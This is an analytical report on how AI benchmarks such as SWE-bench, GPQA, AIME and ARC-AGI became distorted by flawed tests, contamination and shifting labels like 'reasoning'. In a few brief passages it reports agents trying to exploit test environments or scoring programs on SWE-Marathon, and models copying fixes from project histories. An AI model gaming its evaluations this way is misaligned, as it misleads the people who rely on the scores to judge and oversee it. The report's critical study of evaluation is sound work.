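### Flawed tests and remembered fixes

Redefinition aside, SWE-bench Verified had two faults that distorted its scores: contamination, and tests that failed correct patches.

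OpenAI documented both faults in February 2026, after the best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports the company's audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4 per cent). Those 82 are about 16 per cent of all 500 tasks in the benchmark, which is a minimum because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 in the same way.

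In 49 of the flawed tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One task was to make pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of code, use Python's type hints. The hidden tests imported a function called get_annotation, which the issue never mentions, so a working patch that used another name would fail. In 26 other tasks, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out. For example, one original pull request fixed three bugs in a mathematics library, but the task described only the third. Models often fixed that bug correctly and then failed the tests for the other two. The remaining seven tasks had other problems.

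To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns, varying its approach. All three, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash produced the change and its line numbers from a task's ID alone. This shows that each model had been trained on at least some of the material, but not how much that had added to its score. As a rough indication, GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which is worth 6.2 points on a 500-task benchmark. Its reasoning on one of them mentioned that a later version of Django had introduced the parameter that the hidden tests required.

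The two faults make each other worse. A model that remembers the name get_annotation passes a test that an equally good programmer who hadn't seen it would fail. As the leading models come close to solving all the fair tasks, memory accounts for more of the difference between their scores.

Eight months before this audit, Brand and Denain had estimated that only 5 to 10 per cent of the tasks were flawed. They started from 85 tasks that none of the top five systems had solved, examined 40 by hand and judged 14 (35 per cent) invalid. If the same rate held for all 85, about 6 per cent of the benchmark would be flawed. They reached 10 per cent by assuming that it also held for tasks that only one or two systems had solved. OpenAI examined a larger group of hard tasks, with more reviewers for each, and found a higher rate of flaws. Brand and Denain had also been somewhat reassured that maintainers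 had merged every original fix, but a maintainer who merges a fix is approving the code and has no reason to check whether its tests would accept a different correct solution.

Both audits concentrated on tasks that models failed. A test that is too easy to pass would mostly escape such a search.

### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which Deng and colleagues at the data company Scale AI had published in September 2025. SWE-bench Pro has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, and 731 of the tasks are public. Its average reference solution changes 107 lines in four files, whereas 161 of the 500 Verified tasks need only one or two lines changed. To reduce contamination, Deng and colleagues chose public projects whose licences might discourage companies from training on them, and bought private code from start-ups.

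Deng and colleagues also tried to make the tests fair by adding to the task descriptions. Editors wrote a list of requirements based on the hidden tests and, where necessary, named the functions that the tests expected. GPT-5 solved 25.9 per cent of the public tasks with these additions and 8.4 per cent with only the problem description. They attribute the drop to tests that reject valid alternatives. The additions remove that unfairness and make larger engineering tasks scorable, but they also remove much of the work of deciding what to build. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark measures how well a model implements a detailed request and leaves out its ability to resolve ambiguity.

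Scores on the public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. This overstates the improvement, because the 23.3 per cent came from GPT-5 at medium effort with a two-dollar spending limit. At high effort, GPT-5 scored 25.9 per cent with the limit and 41.8 per cent in the main results, which had no such limit. The best model in those results scored 43.6 per cent.

In July 2026 OpenAI published a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated these and a researcher made the final decisions, which put the number of broken tasks at 200, or 27.4 per cent of the benchmark. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task and counted 249 as broken, or 34.1 per cent. OpenAI settled on about 30 per cent and withdrew its recommendation, which had lasted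 five months. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set, found that between 15 and 24 per cent of tasks were unsolvable, a narrower category than broken.

A score of 80.3 per cent is hard to reconcile with those figures. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, a model can earn at most 70 points from the sound ones, so at least 10.3 points must come from broken tasks.

Some broken tasks are too easy because their tests do not check everything the description asks for, so an incomplete patch can pass. These tasks can account for part of the excess but not all of it.

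| Percentage of the 731 public tasks | Agents and researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 27.4 | 34.1 |
| Highest score from sound tasks alone | 72.6 | 65.9 |
| Minimum that must come from broken tasks | 7.7 | 14.4 |
| Tasks with tests that are too weak | 4.1 | 9.4 |
| Minimum from tasks broken in other ways | 3.6 | 5.0 |

The last row covers tasks where the tests demanded something unstated or the description misled the model. A model might pass one by guessing a likely name, picking up a convention from nearby code, or already knowing the answer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro from its rankings because some models were copying solutions from the projects' version histories.

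Developers also knew about the problem. Ganhotra notes that when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it published the model's Pro score with an asterisk about evidence of memorisation, and that Anthropic published Claude Opus 4.7's score with a similar footnote.

### Tests after SWE-bench

By late 2026 several groups had built tests that cover some of what SWE-bench leaves out. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026) gives agents short, natural requests. It contrasts these with a SWE-bench Pro request to add Google Books as a source for a library catalogue, which takes 6,008 characters and names about 39 pieces of code. A short request allows many solutions, so an AI agent writes tests to suit each one. The score also includes measures of code quality.

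Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) scores whether a change could be merged, using criteria that maintainers of open-source projects helped to write. A solution that fails an essential criterion scores zero. Claude Opus 5.5 led in October 2026 with 45.5 per cent. Cognition has a stake in the results because it sells its own coding agent, but its decision to score "mergeability" shows that at least one company in the business does not equate passing tests with finished work.

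Other benchmarks test different kinds of work. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tests models on private code licensed from companies. The top model in September, Claude Fable 5.1, solved 38.8 per cent, though there are only ten tasks. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) has 20 very long tasks, and in June the best agents solved fewer than 30 per cent. In 13.8 per cent of attempts, agents tried to exploit the test environment or the scoring program. SWE-bench's creators have also announced new benchmarks on its website. CodeClash gives models goals to pursue instead of set tasks, and ProgramBench requires them to write whole programs from scratch.

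With so many tests, how capable a model appears depends heavily on which one its developer quotes. GPT-6 Astra scored 74.1 per cent on DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, and 42.8 on FrontierCode 2.0. Even scores on the same test may not be comparable. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) examined four DeepSWE scores, from 67.4 to 75.4 per cent, that companies announced in one week of September. Each score measured a model together with its tools, prompts and time limits, which differed between companies, so the scores did not rank the models themselves.

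### Whether agents got better at the job

Coding models did improve enormously while SWE-bench was the standard, and some of the evidence for this does not depend on benchmarks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, recall an earlier METR trial in which AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20 per cent slower in the first half of 2025. METR started a new trial that August, but many developers refused to take part because they might have to work without AI. Their refusal made the results unreliable and probably made the tools look less helpful than they were. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) nevertheless concludes that newer models were materially speeding developers up.

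Larger pieces of work show the same trend. Epoch AI studied 7,524 changes merged into OpenAI's public Codex project between April 2025 and June 2026, and had AI models estimate how long each would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor merged work estimated at more than 24 hours. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's own estimates for research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Agents completed an estimated 23 per cent of these without human help in March 2026 and 46 per cent in October. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, November 2026) adds that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

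The blog Entropic Thoughts inferred from METR's study of maintainers that language models had not improved at programming for over a year, because a flat line predicted the acceptance rates better than a rising one. Five models are too few to support that conclusion, and the acceptance rate hides some of the progress. The rate barely changed between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, but on many issues the earlier model's patch failed the hidden tests while the later model's fell short only on code quality, so the later patches were closer to being usable.

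Real improvement does not justify substituting test results for engineering ability, because an agent can get much better at engineering and still be worse at it than its results suggest. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests by agents and 5,044 by people in the same projects, and found that the odds of a change later needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents. Maintainers also have to deal with AI submissions they do not want. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) found that low-value AI submissions increased from mid-2025 and peaked in May 2026, although this partly reflects how easy it has become for people to send them.

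Barnett's results also favour the agents in one respect, because the agent that had written the faulty change also wrote 69.6 per cent of the later fixes. A SWE-bench task ends when the tests pass, so its score includes neither the faults that appear afterwards nor their repairs.

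## What developers now call reasoning

LiveCodeBench, another coding test, was introduced in 2024 as a benchmark "for evaluating code capabilities", but by 2025 several AI companies were presenting its scores as evidence of "reasoning".

Company announcements are a good place to watch a word's meaning change, because they usually put each benchmark score under a heading. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) read the 2025 announcements of 139 models from 11 developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek. They recorded all 231 benchmarks that the announcements highlighted and compared the headings with what each benchmark's creators had said it measured.

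### One coding test, several headings

Only 53.7 per cent of the announcements that cited LiveCodeBench presented it as a coding test. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai put it under reasoning, and DeepSeek and Z.ai also used it as evidence that their models could work as agents. xAI first listed it under "Coding" and later under "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Alibaba put it under headings that included "post-training" and "text".

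The other 46.3 per cent were therefore not all claims about reasoning, and some may have had no heading. LiveCodeBench can fairly be called a reasoning test, since solving a programming problem takes plenty of reasoning. But the heading affects what readers conclude, because someone who compares two companies' "reasoning" results may be comparing a programming test with a chemistry exam.

The study covers only one year, so it cannot show when the headings began to diverge from the creators' descriptions. One author sorted the benchmarks into categories and the co-authors reviewed the choices, which is weaker than having several people sort them independently. The LiveCodeBench result depends little on that sorting, because its creators plainly described it as a coding test. The study also left out model cards, the technical documents that accompany many releases, where developers may describe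 the same tests more carefully.

### Questions that a search engine cannot answer

The use of GPQA moved further from its original purpose. It was designed for research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising an AI system whose answers the supervisors cannot easily check. This research needs questions that experts can answer but other people cannot, even with the internet. Such questions also suit a leaderboard, because they are hard and a program can mark the answers. By 2025 GPQA Diamond, a selection of the questions, was the most popular benchmark among Western developers, who cited it as a general sign of ability. Yet nine in ten of its questions are about chemistry or physics, so a high score is much weaker evidence of general ability than of ability in those subjects.

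GPQA Diamond is one of five general-knowledge tests that Baack and colleagues examined closely, and 74.5 per cent of the announcements cited at least one of the five.

| Test | Stated purpose | Largest subjects |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Measure knowledge across many fields | Science, technology and mathematics 33%, humanities 23% |
| MMLU-Pro | Add questions that need more reasoning to MMLU | Mathematics 11%, physics 11%, chemistry 9%, law 9% |
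| MMMU | Test college-level knowledge and reasoning with text and images | Engineering 26%, science 23%, medicine 17% |
| GPQA Diamond | Support experiments on supervising AI | Chemistry 47%, physics 43%, biology 10% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Test knowledge at the frontier of science | Mathematics 41%, biology and medicine 11% |

Baack and colleagues conclude that these tests claim to cover knowledge or reasoning in general but mostly cover science, technology and mathematics. That is true of GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, but too strong for the other three. Across all five, 30.4 per cent of questions are about science, including mathematics, and another 11.6 per cent are about technology and engineering, compared with 18.8 per cent about the humanities and social sciences.

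A more serious problem is that all five tests distinguish reasoning from knowledge, but none defines the difference. The MMLU-Pro paper gives its clearest hint in an analysis of a model's mistakes, where it counts recalling the right facts but drawing the wrong conclusion from them as a failure of logical reasoning. That is close to the ordinary meaning of the word. Yet the same paper calls mathematics and physics "reasoning-focused" and history and law "knowledge-heavy", even though a judge who decides whether an old precedent covers a new kind of contract is also reasoning in the ordinary sense.

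GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam asked for questions whose answers are hard to look up, to keep models from succeeding by simple retrieval. Baack and colleagues object that this confuses scarce information with difficult thinking. The name of a village postmaster in 1911 may be very hard to find, but stating it takes no reasoning. Humanity's Last Exam also says that its mathematics problems test "deep reasoning skills broadly applicable across multiple academic areas". Several teams have since run experiments to check whether mathematical skill applies that broadly.

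### Definitions in research papers

Companies have an interest in flattering headings. The review of benchmark papers by Bean and colleagues shows whether researchers were more precise. They began with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They searched titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", which left 2,189. A language model screened out unsuitable articles, leaving 522, and 29 expert reviewers then chose the final 445.

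Reasoning was the subject of 18.5 per cent of these articles, compared with 5.7 per cent for writing code. The earlier figures from this review imply that, across all subjects, only about 41 per cent of articles gave a widely agreed definition. The reviewers' judgements were only moderately consistent. When two people reviewed the same 46 articles, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The review also missed benchmarks that companies released without publishing at a conference.

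In *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues describe a shift over the past decade from well-defined targets, such as recognising handwritten digits, to vague ones, such as reasoning. They consider the GSM8K problem set a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics. They are less comfortable when people interpret its scores as evidence of "logical reasoning", because the problems also test reading comprehension and arithmetic.

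*Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes a workshop there in which experts showed how far they agreed with provocative statements by walking to different parts of the room. There was almost no consensus on how to define reasoning in AI, or on whether AI systems reason at all. The workshop also discussed the "jingle fallacy", the mistake of treating two things as the same because they share a name.

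### Rewarding answers that a program can check

Most benchmark designers prefer answers that a program can mark. In Bean and colleagues' review, 81.3 per cent of the benchmarks relied at least partly on exact matches with a correct answer. Developers now use the same kind of marking to train models.

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it a reward. To train chatbots, developers usually take the reward from a *reward model*, a second network that has learned from human preferences to predict which responses people will like. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* replaces the reward model with a check for correctness. For a problem x with the known answer a(x), a response y earns

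r(x, y) = 1 if the final answer in y matches a(x), and 0 if it does not.

In a common version, the model writes eight responses to the same problem. Suppose two are correct. The average reward is 0.25, so the correct responses score 0.75 above average and the others 0.25 below it. The training program adjusts the model to make responses like the two correct ones more likely and responses like the other six less likely. If all eight are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. A developer therefore needs many problems that the model solves only some of the time, each with an answer that a program can check.

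Mathematics and programming contests supply many such problems. AIME, an American school mathematics contest, is especially convenient because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, whereas an essay on the causes of a war has no single correct answer to match. The 2025 AIME problems were also the most popular benchmark in Baack and colleagues' study, cited in 46.8 per cent of announcements. Mathematics has high benchmark legibility, and with this kind of training, legibility affects what a model practises as well as how people rank it.

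Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, report that the vast majority of research on reinforcement learning for reasoning trained and tested models only on mathematics and code. To go beyond these two subjects, they built a collection called Guru, which adds science, logic puzzles, tables and predicting what a program will do. They removed duplicates, problems that were too easy, and problems with unreliable answers, which left 54,400 of about 162,000 mathematics problems and only 3,600 of 232,000 science questions. Mathematics and code still made up 79 per cent of the finished collection.

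*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says the main advantage of this training is that it has no flawed reward model to exploit, because it uses no reward model at all. It identifies one way the training can still fail: a wrong solution may pass the check. But even with a perfect check, the training would leave out problems that nobody knows how to check.

"Reasoning model" became the usual name for systems that developers trained in this way or trained to imitate such systems' worked solutions. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities*, studied more than 20 of them, all with impressive results in mathematics. They explain that mathematics became a popular proxy for reasoning because its problems are well posed and its answers are easy to verify.

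They classed LiveCodeBench and GPQA Diamond as "other reasoning" and MC-TACO, a test of common sense about time, as "non-reasoning". Under this classification, working out that a holiday probably lasts longer than a walk does not count as reasoning. Baack and colleagues classify such tests differently, and define common sense as knowledge and reasoning applied to everyday situations.

### Whether mathematical training carries over

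The broad label "reasoning" would be fair if training on mathematics improved reasoning in general. Huan and colleagues found that most of the models they examined had improved in mathematics but not elsewhere, though the training method made a large difference. To isolate the method's effect, they trained copies of the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen3-14B on the same mathematics problems. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers, and another to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions.

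| Test | Before training | Reinforcement | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone made the model better at science and coding without making it worse at following instructions. Imitation produced almost the same gain in mathematics but made the model worse at coding and following instructions. One can therefore infer little about a model's other abilities from a high mathematics score without knowing how the developer trained it.

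Other experiments found less transfer. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, with reinforcement learning on one subject at a time. Their logic problems were about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth.

| Test | Gain from mathematics training (points) | Gain from training on the same subject (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Science (GPQA) | 9.0 | 27.3 |
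| Logic | 9.0 | 76.6 |
| Puzzles | 3.8 | 26.7 |

The order of subjects also mattered. A model trained on science and then mathematics lost 12.9 points on GPQA, while one trained on mathematics first did slightly better than a model trained on science alone.

Some of the gain on GPQA may have nothing to do with reasoning. Yang and colleagues' model scored 10.7 per cent before the mathematics training, well below the 25 per cent or so expected from guessing among GPQA's four options, so it must often have failed to give an answer in the required form. When Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested the same model on GPQA Diamond with a different procedure in *Where and What to Reward*, it scored 43.4 per cent both before and after training on mathematics.

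Logic puzzles are a sharper test, because almost anyone would call solving them reasoning. In a zebra puzzle, a list of clues such as "the Norwegian lives next to the blue house" determines who lives where. Cheng and colleagues compared their own model, trained on all six subjects in Guru, with Open-Reasoner-Zero, which other researchers had trained mainly on mathematics. Both models had 32 billion parameters. Open-Reasoner-Zero scored higher on AIME, with 47.5 per cent against the Guru model's 34.9, but it scored only 0.5 per cent on zebra puzzles, against the Guru model's 45.2.

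This comparison exaggerates the difference in reasoning. The Guru model had practised on zebra puzzles. Also, because the scoring gave partial credit, filling in the grid at random should have scored above 0.5 per cent, so Open-Reasoner-Zero may often have produced no answer the program could read. Even so, the model's skill at contest mathematics did not give it a usable ability to do a fairly simple kind of deduction.

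Selecting for harder mathematics can also make a model worse at other tasks. When Cheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mostly difficult problems instead of a mixture, its AIME score rose from 15.8 to 21.7 per cent, but its score on HumanEval, a test of short programming exercises, fell from 82.3 to 73.1. Evidence on how mathematics training affects coding is mixed. *Can One Domain Help Others* (2025) found that it often made models worse at coding, while Yin and colleagues found a large improvement.

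Yin and colleagues also ran an experiment that most earlier studies had left out. They trained one copy of the 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 mathematics problems, with a program checking the answers, and another on 5,000 ordinary chat requests, with a reward model scoring the responses without reference answers.

| Test | Before training | Mathematics, checked answers | Chat, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
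| Mathematics (MATH500) | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| Coding (HumanEval) | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| Science (GPQA Diamond) | 43.4 | 43.4 | 49.0 |
| Open-ended requests (Arena-Hard) | 26.5 | 64.2 | 79.4 |

The chat-trained model did almost as well on mathematics as the model trained on mathematics with checked answers. The mathematics model had a clearer advantage only on the hardest contest problems, averaging 14.3 per cent on AIME against the chat model's 11.7. The chat model was well ahead on open-ended requests. A language model scored those responses and may have given high scores to the same features as the reward model, but the chat model still led after a correction for length and formatting.

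Cheng and colleagues suggest an explanation that fits most of these results. Pretraining text contains a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so almost any reinforcement learning helps models use what they have already learned about those subjects. It contains fewer logic grids and data tables, so models need to train on those directly. If so, a model that codes better after mathematics training may only have become better at using two skills it already had, and its gains do not show that the training built a general ability to reason.

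All these experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, usually trained on a few thousand problems in each subject. The results show that a mathematics score alone is weak evidence of how broadly a model can reason. They do not establish how broadly leading companies' models can reason, because those models are much larger and trained on far more kinds of task.

### From contest problems to open theorems

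Within mathematics, the case for contest problems is much stronger. There were good reasons to doubt them, since they are short and have known answers. Bean and colleagues point out that AIME forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A system could plausibly have become excellent at such problems and remained useless for research.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. It wrote out its results in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof (Computational Complexity blog, 2026). On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 with deep consequences for the distribution of prime numbers. Williams (2026) reports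 in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people have ever written in the language.

The checking took about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis. Several proof checkers then accepted the proof, including two that have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof.

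A system that helps to prove the Riemann hypothesis has a great deal of mathematical ability by any earlier description of the term. The old and new meanings agree, so by the working test there is no redefinition here. Contest scores were a proxy for mathematical ability, and selecting for them was part of a process that produced that ability.

It is harder to say how much contest training contributed. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites reporting that Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated work, so the proof also depended on an expert. But OpenAI had released 377 mathematical results in October, most of them from a single prompt, so expert guidance cannot explain all the progress.

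Mathematics also has the advantage that a program such as Lean can check the argument itself, whereas a check of the final answer can reward a lucky guess or a faulty argument. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* lists Lean among the tools that can supply rewards in training. Because a proof that passes is correct, the proxy is very nearly the target. No comparable program can check a legal opinion or a patient's treatment plan.

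Even a proof has a part that is hard to check. Alpöge published no version for human readers, and said that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Torres observes that the checks show the proof is correct but do not explain it. Mathematicians also want to know why a theorem is true, and may need years to extract the ideas from this proof.

### Reasoning outside mathematics

There is strong evidence that developers use "reasoning" inconsistently. They disagree with the tests' creators, with other companies and sometimes with their own earlier announcements. There is moderate evidence that the word's meaning has narrowed. Many researchers and companies have used it mainly for mathematics, science and code, and at least one research team excluded common sense from it. But the working test cannot settle whether the meaning has narrowed, because researchers never agreed on a definition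 of reasoning.

Open-Reasoner-Zero comes closest to being a system that can reason in one sense of the word but not in another. It is called a reasoning model because of how it was trained, but it failed almost completely at puzzles that consist of drawing conclusions from clues. This evidence is suggestive but not decisive, because the answer format may have caused some of the failures.

The use of "reasoning" was also still changing. During 2025, a shrinking share of developers' announcements cited tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge, while a growing share cited tests of planning and tool use. The designers of some general-knowledge tests had already taken their aims from definitions of artificial general intelligence, an even broader and more contested term.

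## General intelligence, from chess to ARC and scored definitions

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is roughly the ability to do any intellectual task that a person can. No test covers all of those tasks, so anyone who wants to measure progress has to choose a few. For decades many researchers chose chess. When a machine beat the world champion, people revised their concept of intelligence so that playing chess well no longer counted as evidence of it.

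### Chess

The Computer History Museum traces the choice of chess to the founders of AI research, who took from Western philosophy the idea that logic and problem-solving are the core of intelligence. Chess also had a scoring system that researchers could use for machines, since every tournament player has a numerical rating, as an article in the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's pointed out.

Most chess programs came to rely on a method called minimax. The program lists its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own answers to those, and so on for a fixed number of turns. It then scores each resulting position, for instance by counting the pieces. Working backwards, it chooses the move that leads to the best score if the opponent always picks the reply that is worst for the program. No program can search a whole game this way, because with 38 legal moves at each turn and 84 turns in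 a typical master's game, there are 38⁸⁴ possible sequences, a number with 133 digits. But a faster computer can look further ahead and so win more games.

Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, argues that chess tournaments steered the whole field of AI. The title refers to the fruit fly, which geneticists adopted because it was easy to keep in a laboratory. The fly suited research on heredity, which flourished while embryology suffered. Tournaments similarly rewarded deep search and drew AI researchers away from methods that might have taught them more about intelligence in general. Computers got much better at chess, Ensmenger writes, but "increasingly no one much cared".

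Like the claim that BLEU delayed neural translation, this argument depends on what researchers would otherwise have done, which nobody can observe. Search also remained useful beyond games. When OpenAI's o3 model did well on a reasoning test in 2024, the test's inventor, François Chollet, guessed that the model was searching among possible chains of reasoning, somewhat as game-playing programs search among moves.

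On 11 May 1997, Garry Kasparov lost the deciding game of a match against IBM's Deep Blue. Herbert Simon, one of AI's founders, and William Chase had written in 1973 that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. Deep Blue was such a machine, but hardly anyone said that its builders had reached that core. One way to describe the reaction is that people raised the standard for intelligence once a machine had met it.

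The other description is that people corrected a bad proxy. A person who plays chess well has learned it with a mind that can also learn law or cookery, so their chess skill is some evidence of their general intelligence. Deep Blue could only play chess, which showed that this inference does not hold for machines as it does for people.

Both descriptions fit the event because they attribute different beliefs to people before 1997. If people thought that mastering chess *was* a high form of intelligence, they changed the definition, but if they thought it was a sign of intelligence, they kept the definition and stopped treating chess as a sign of it. The records support both readings. Claude Shannon, who published the first article on programming a computer to play chess, wrote in 1950 that success would force people either to admit that machines could think or to narrow their concept of thinking.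 Someone would have needed to write down before the match what else an intelligent machine would have to do to settle which reading was right.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet tried to write down something of the kind in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). The paper argues that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can buy skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. It defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills across a range of tasks. Schematically, each task contributes

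skill × difficulty of generalising / (priors + experience),

where priors are what the system knew at the start and experience is what it has seen since. Deep Blue had great skill, but its programmers had supplied nearly all of it, so the denominator was huge.

The full formula measures these quantities by the lengths of the shortest possible computer programs, which no general procedure can calculate. Chollet's paper therefore introduced a proxy, a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as filling in every enclosed shape, and applies it to a new grid.

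The ARC puzzles are meant to hold solvers' prior knowledge and experience roughly constant. They require only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea of an object and some basic geometry, and every solver gets the same few examples of an unfamiliar rule. If those limits hold, whoever solves more puzzles is learning more efficiently. But the score only counts solved puzzles, so a system that has practised on a million similar puzzles, or tries a million rules on each one, gets the same credit as a person who sees the answer in half a minute.

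ARC was designed partly in reaction to game-playing machines, but almost immediately it too rewarded search. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, reports that the winner of the first contest in 2020 solved about 20 per cent of the private puzzles. The program searched by brute force through combinations of hand-written operations, and this approach dominated for three more years.

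### From o3 to ARC-AGI-2

Language models scored very low on ARC-AGI-1 until December 2024, when a preview version of o3 scored 75.7 per cent, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computing. OpenAI had trained it on three-quarters of the public practice puzzles. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks, but wrote that o3 was not AGI because it still failed some very easy puzzles. He proposed a different criterion, under which AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

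Three months later, the foundation released ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles. The new set left out the kinds of puzzle that brute-force search had solved and added ones in which several rules interact. ARC Prize (2025) also announced that every score would now appear with a cost.

| Date | Test | System | Score (%) | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | o3 preview, less computing | 75.7 | $26 |
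| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | o3 preview, more computing | 87.5 | $4,560 |
| March 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | o3 preview, less computing (estimate) | 4 | $200 |
| December 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6 | $2.20 |
| December 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Poetiq's system, using Gemini 3 Pro | 54 | about $30 |

The foundation has revised its cost estimates for o3 more than once as its pricing assumptions changed, so the $26 and $200 figures are not comparable. The fall in the score is more informative, because a system close to the supposed human level on one set of puzzles scored close to zero on another set in the same format.

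ARC-AGI-2 includes only puzzles that at least two people solved within two attempts, which is why the "human panel" scores 100 per cent. The average participant scored 60 per cent. Chollet had predicted that a smart person would score over 95. Whether a machine has caught up with people therefore depends on whether it is compared with a typical person or with the most successful members of a group.

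By the end of 2025, OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all reported ARC scores in documents accompanying new models, and ARC Prize (2025) suspected that training on similar puzzles was raising the scores. Language models receive the puzzles as grids of numbers. While solving one, Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours that ARC uses, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The model must have seen a good deal of ARC material. ARC Prize could not tell how much this exposure had helped, or whether it was deliberate.

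Keeping the test puzzles secret does not prevent this kind of practice. A developer can have a model invent puzzles in the ARC style, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, repeating the process millions of times. The model then attempts the secret puzzles with far more relevant experience than Chollet's formula allows for. This is score inflation, because the foundation's idea of intelligence has not changed.

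In December 2026, Yi-Chia Chen's system scored 91.25 per cent on the contest's private puzzles, well above the average participant and somewhat below the panel. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed the 85 per cent mark that the organisers had set for the grand prize, and that a network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69 per cent on the public leaderboard. Claude Opus 4.5, which can also write software and discuss contracts, had scored about the same a year earlier, so an ARC score is evidently a poor guide to what else a system can do.

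*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading entry, which shows how much engineering such scores can involve. The system scored 87.22 per cent on the public leaderboard with four modest graphics processors. Separate agents write and test programs for each puzzle, and another agent revises their answers. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices rather than any one component.

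### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a few possible actions, but gets no instructions and no statement of the goal. The test measures how many actions the player needs. For a level that takes the human baseline h actions and the machine a actions, the score is

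S = [min(1.15, h/a)]².

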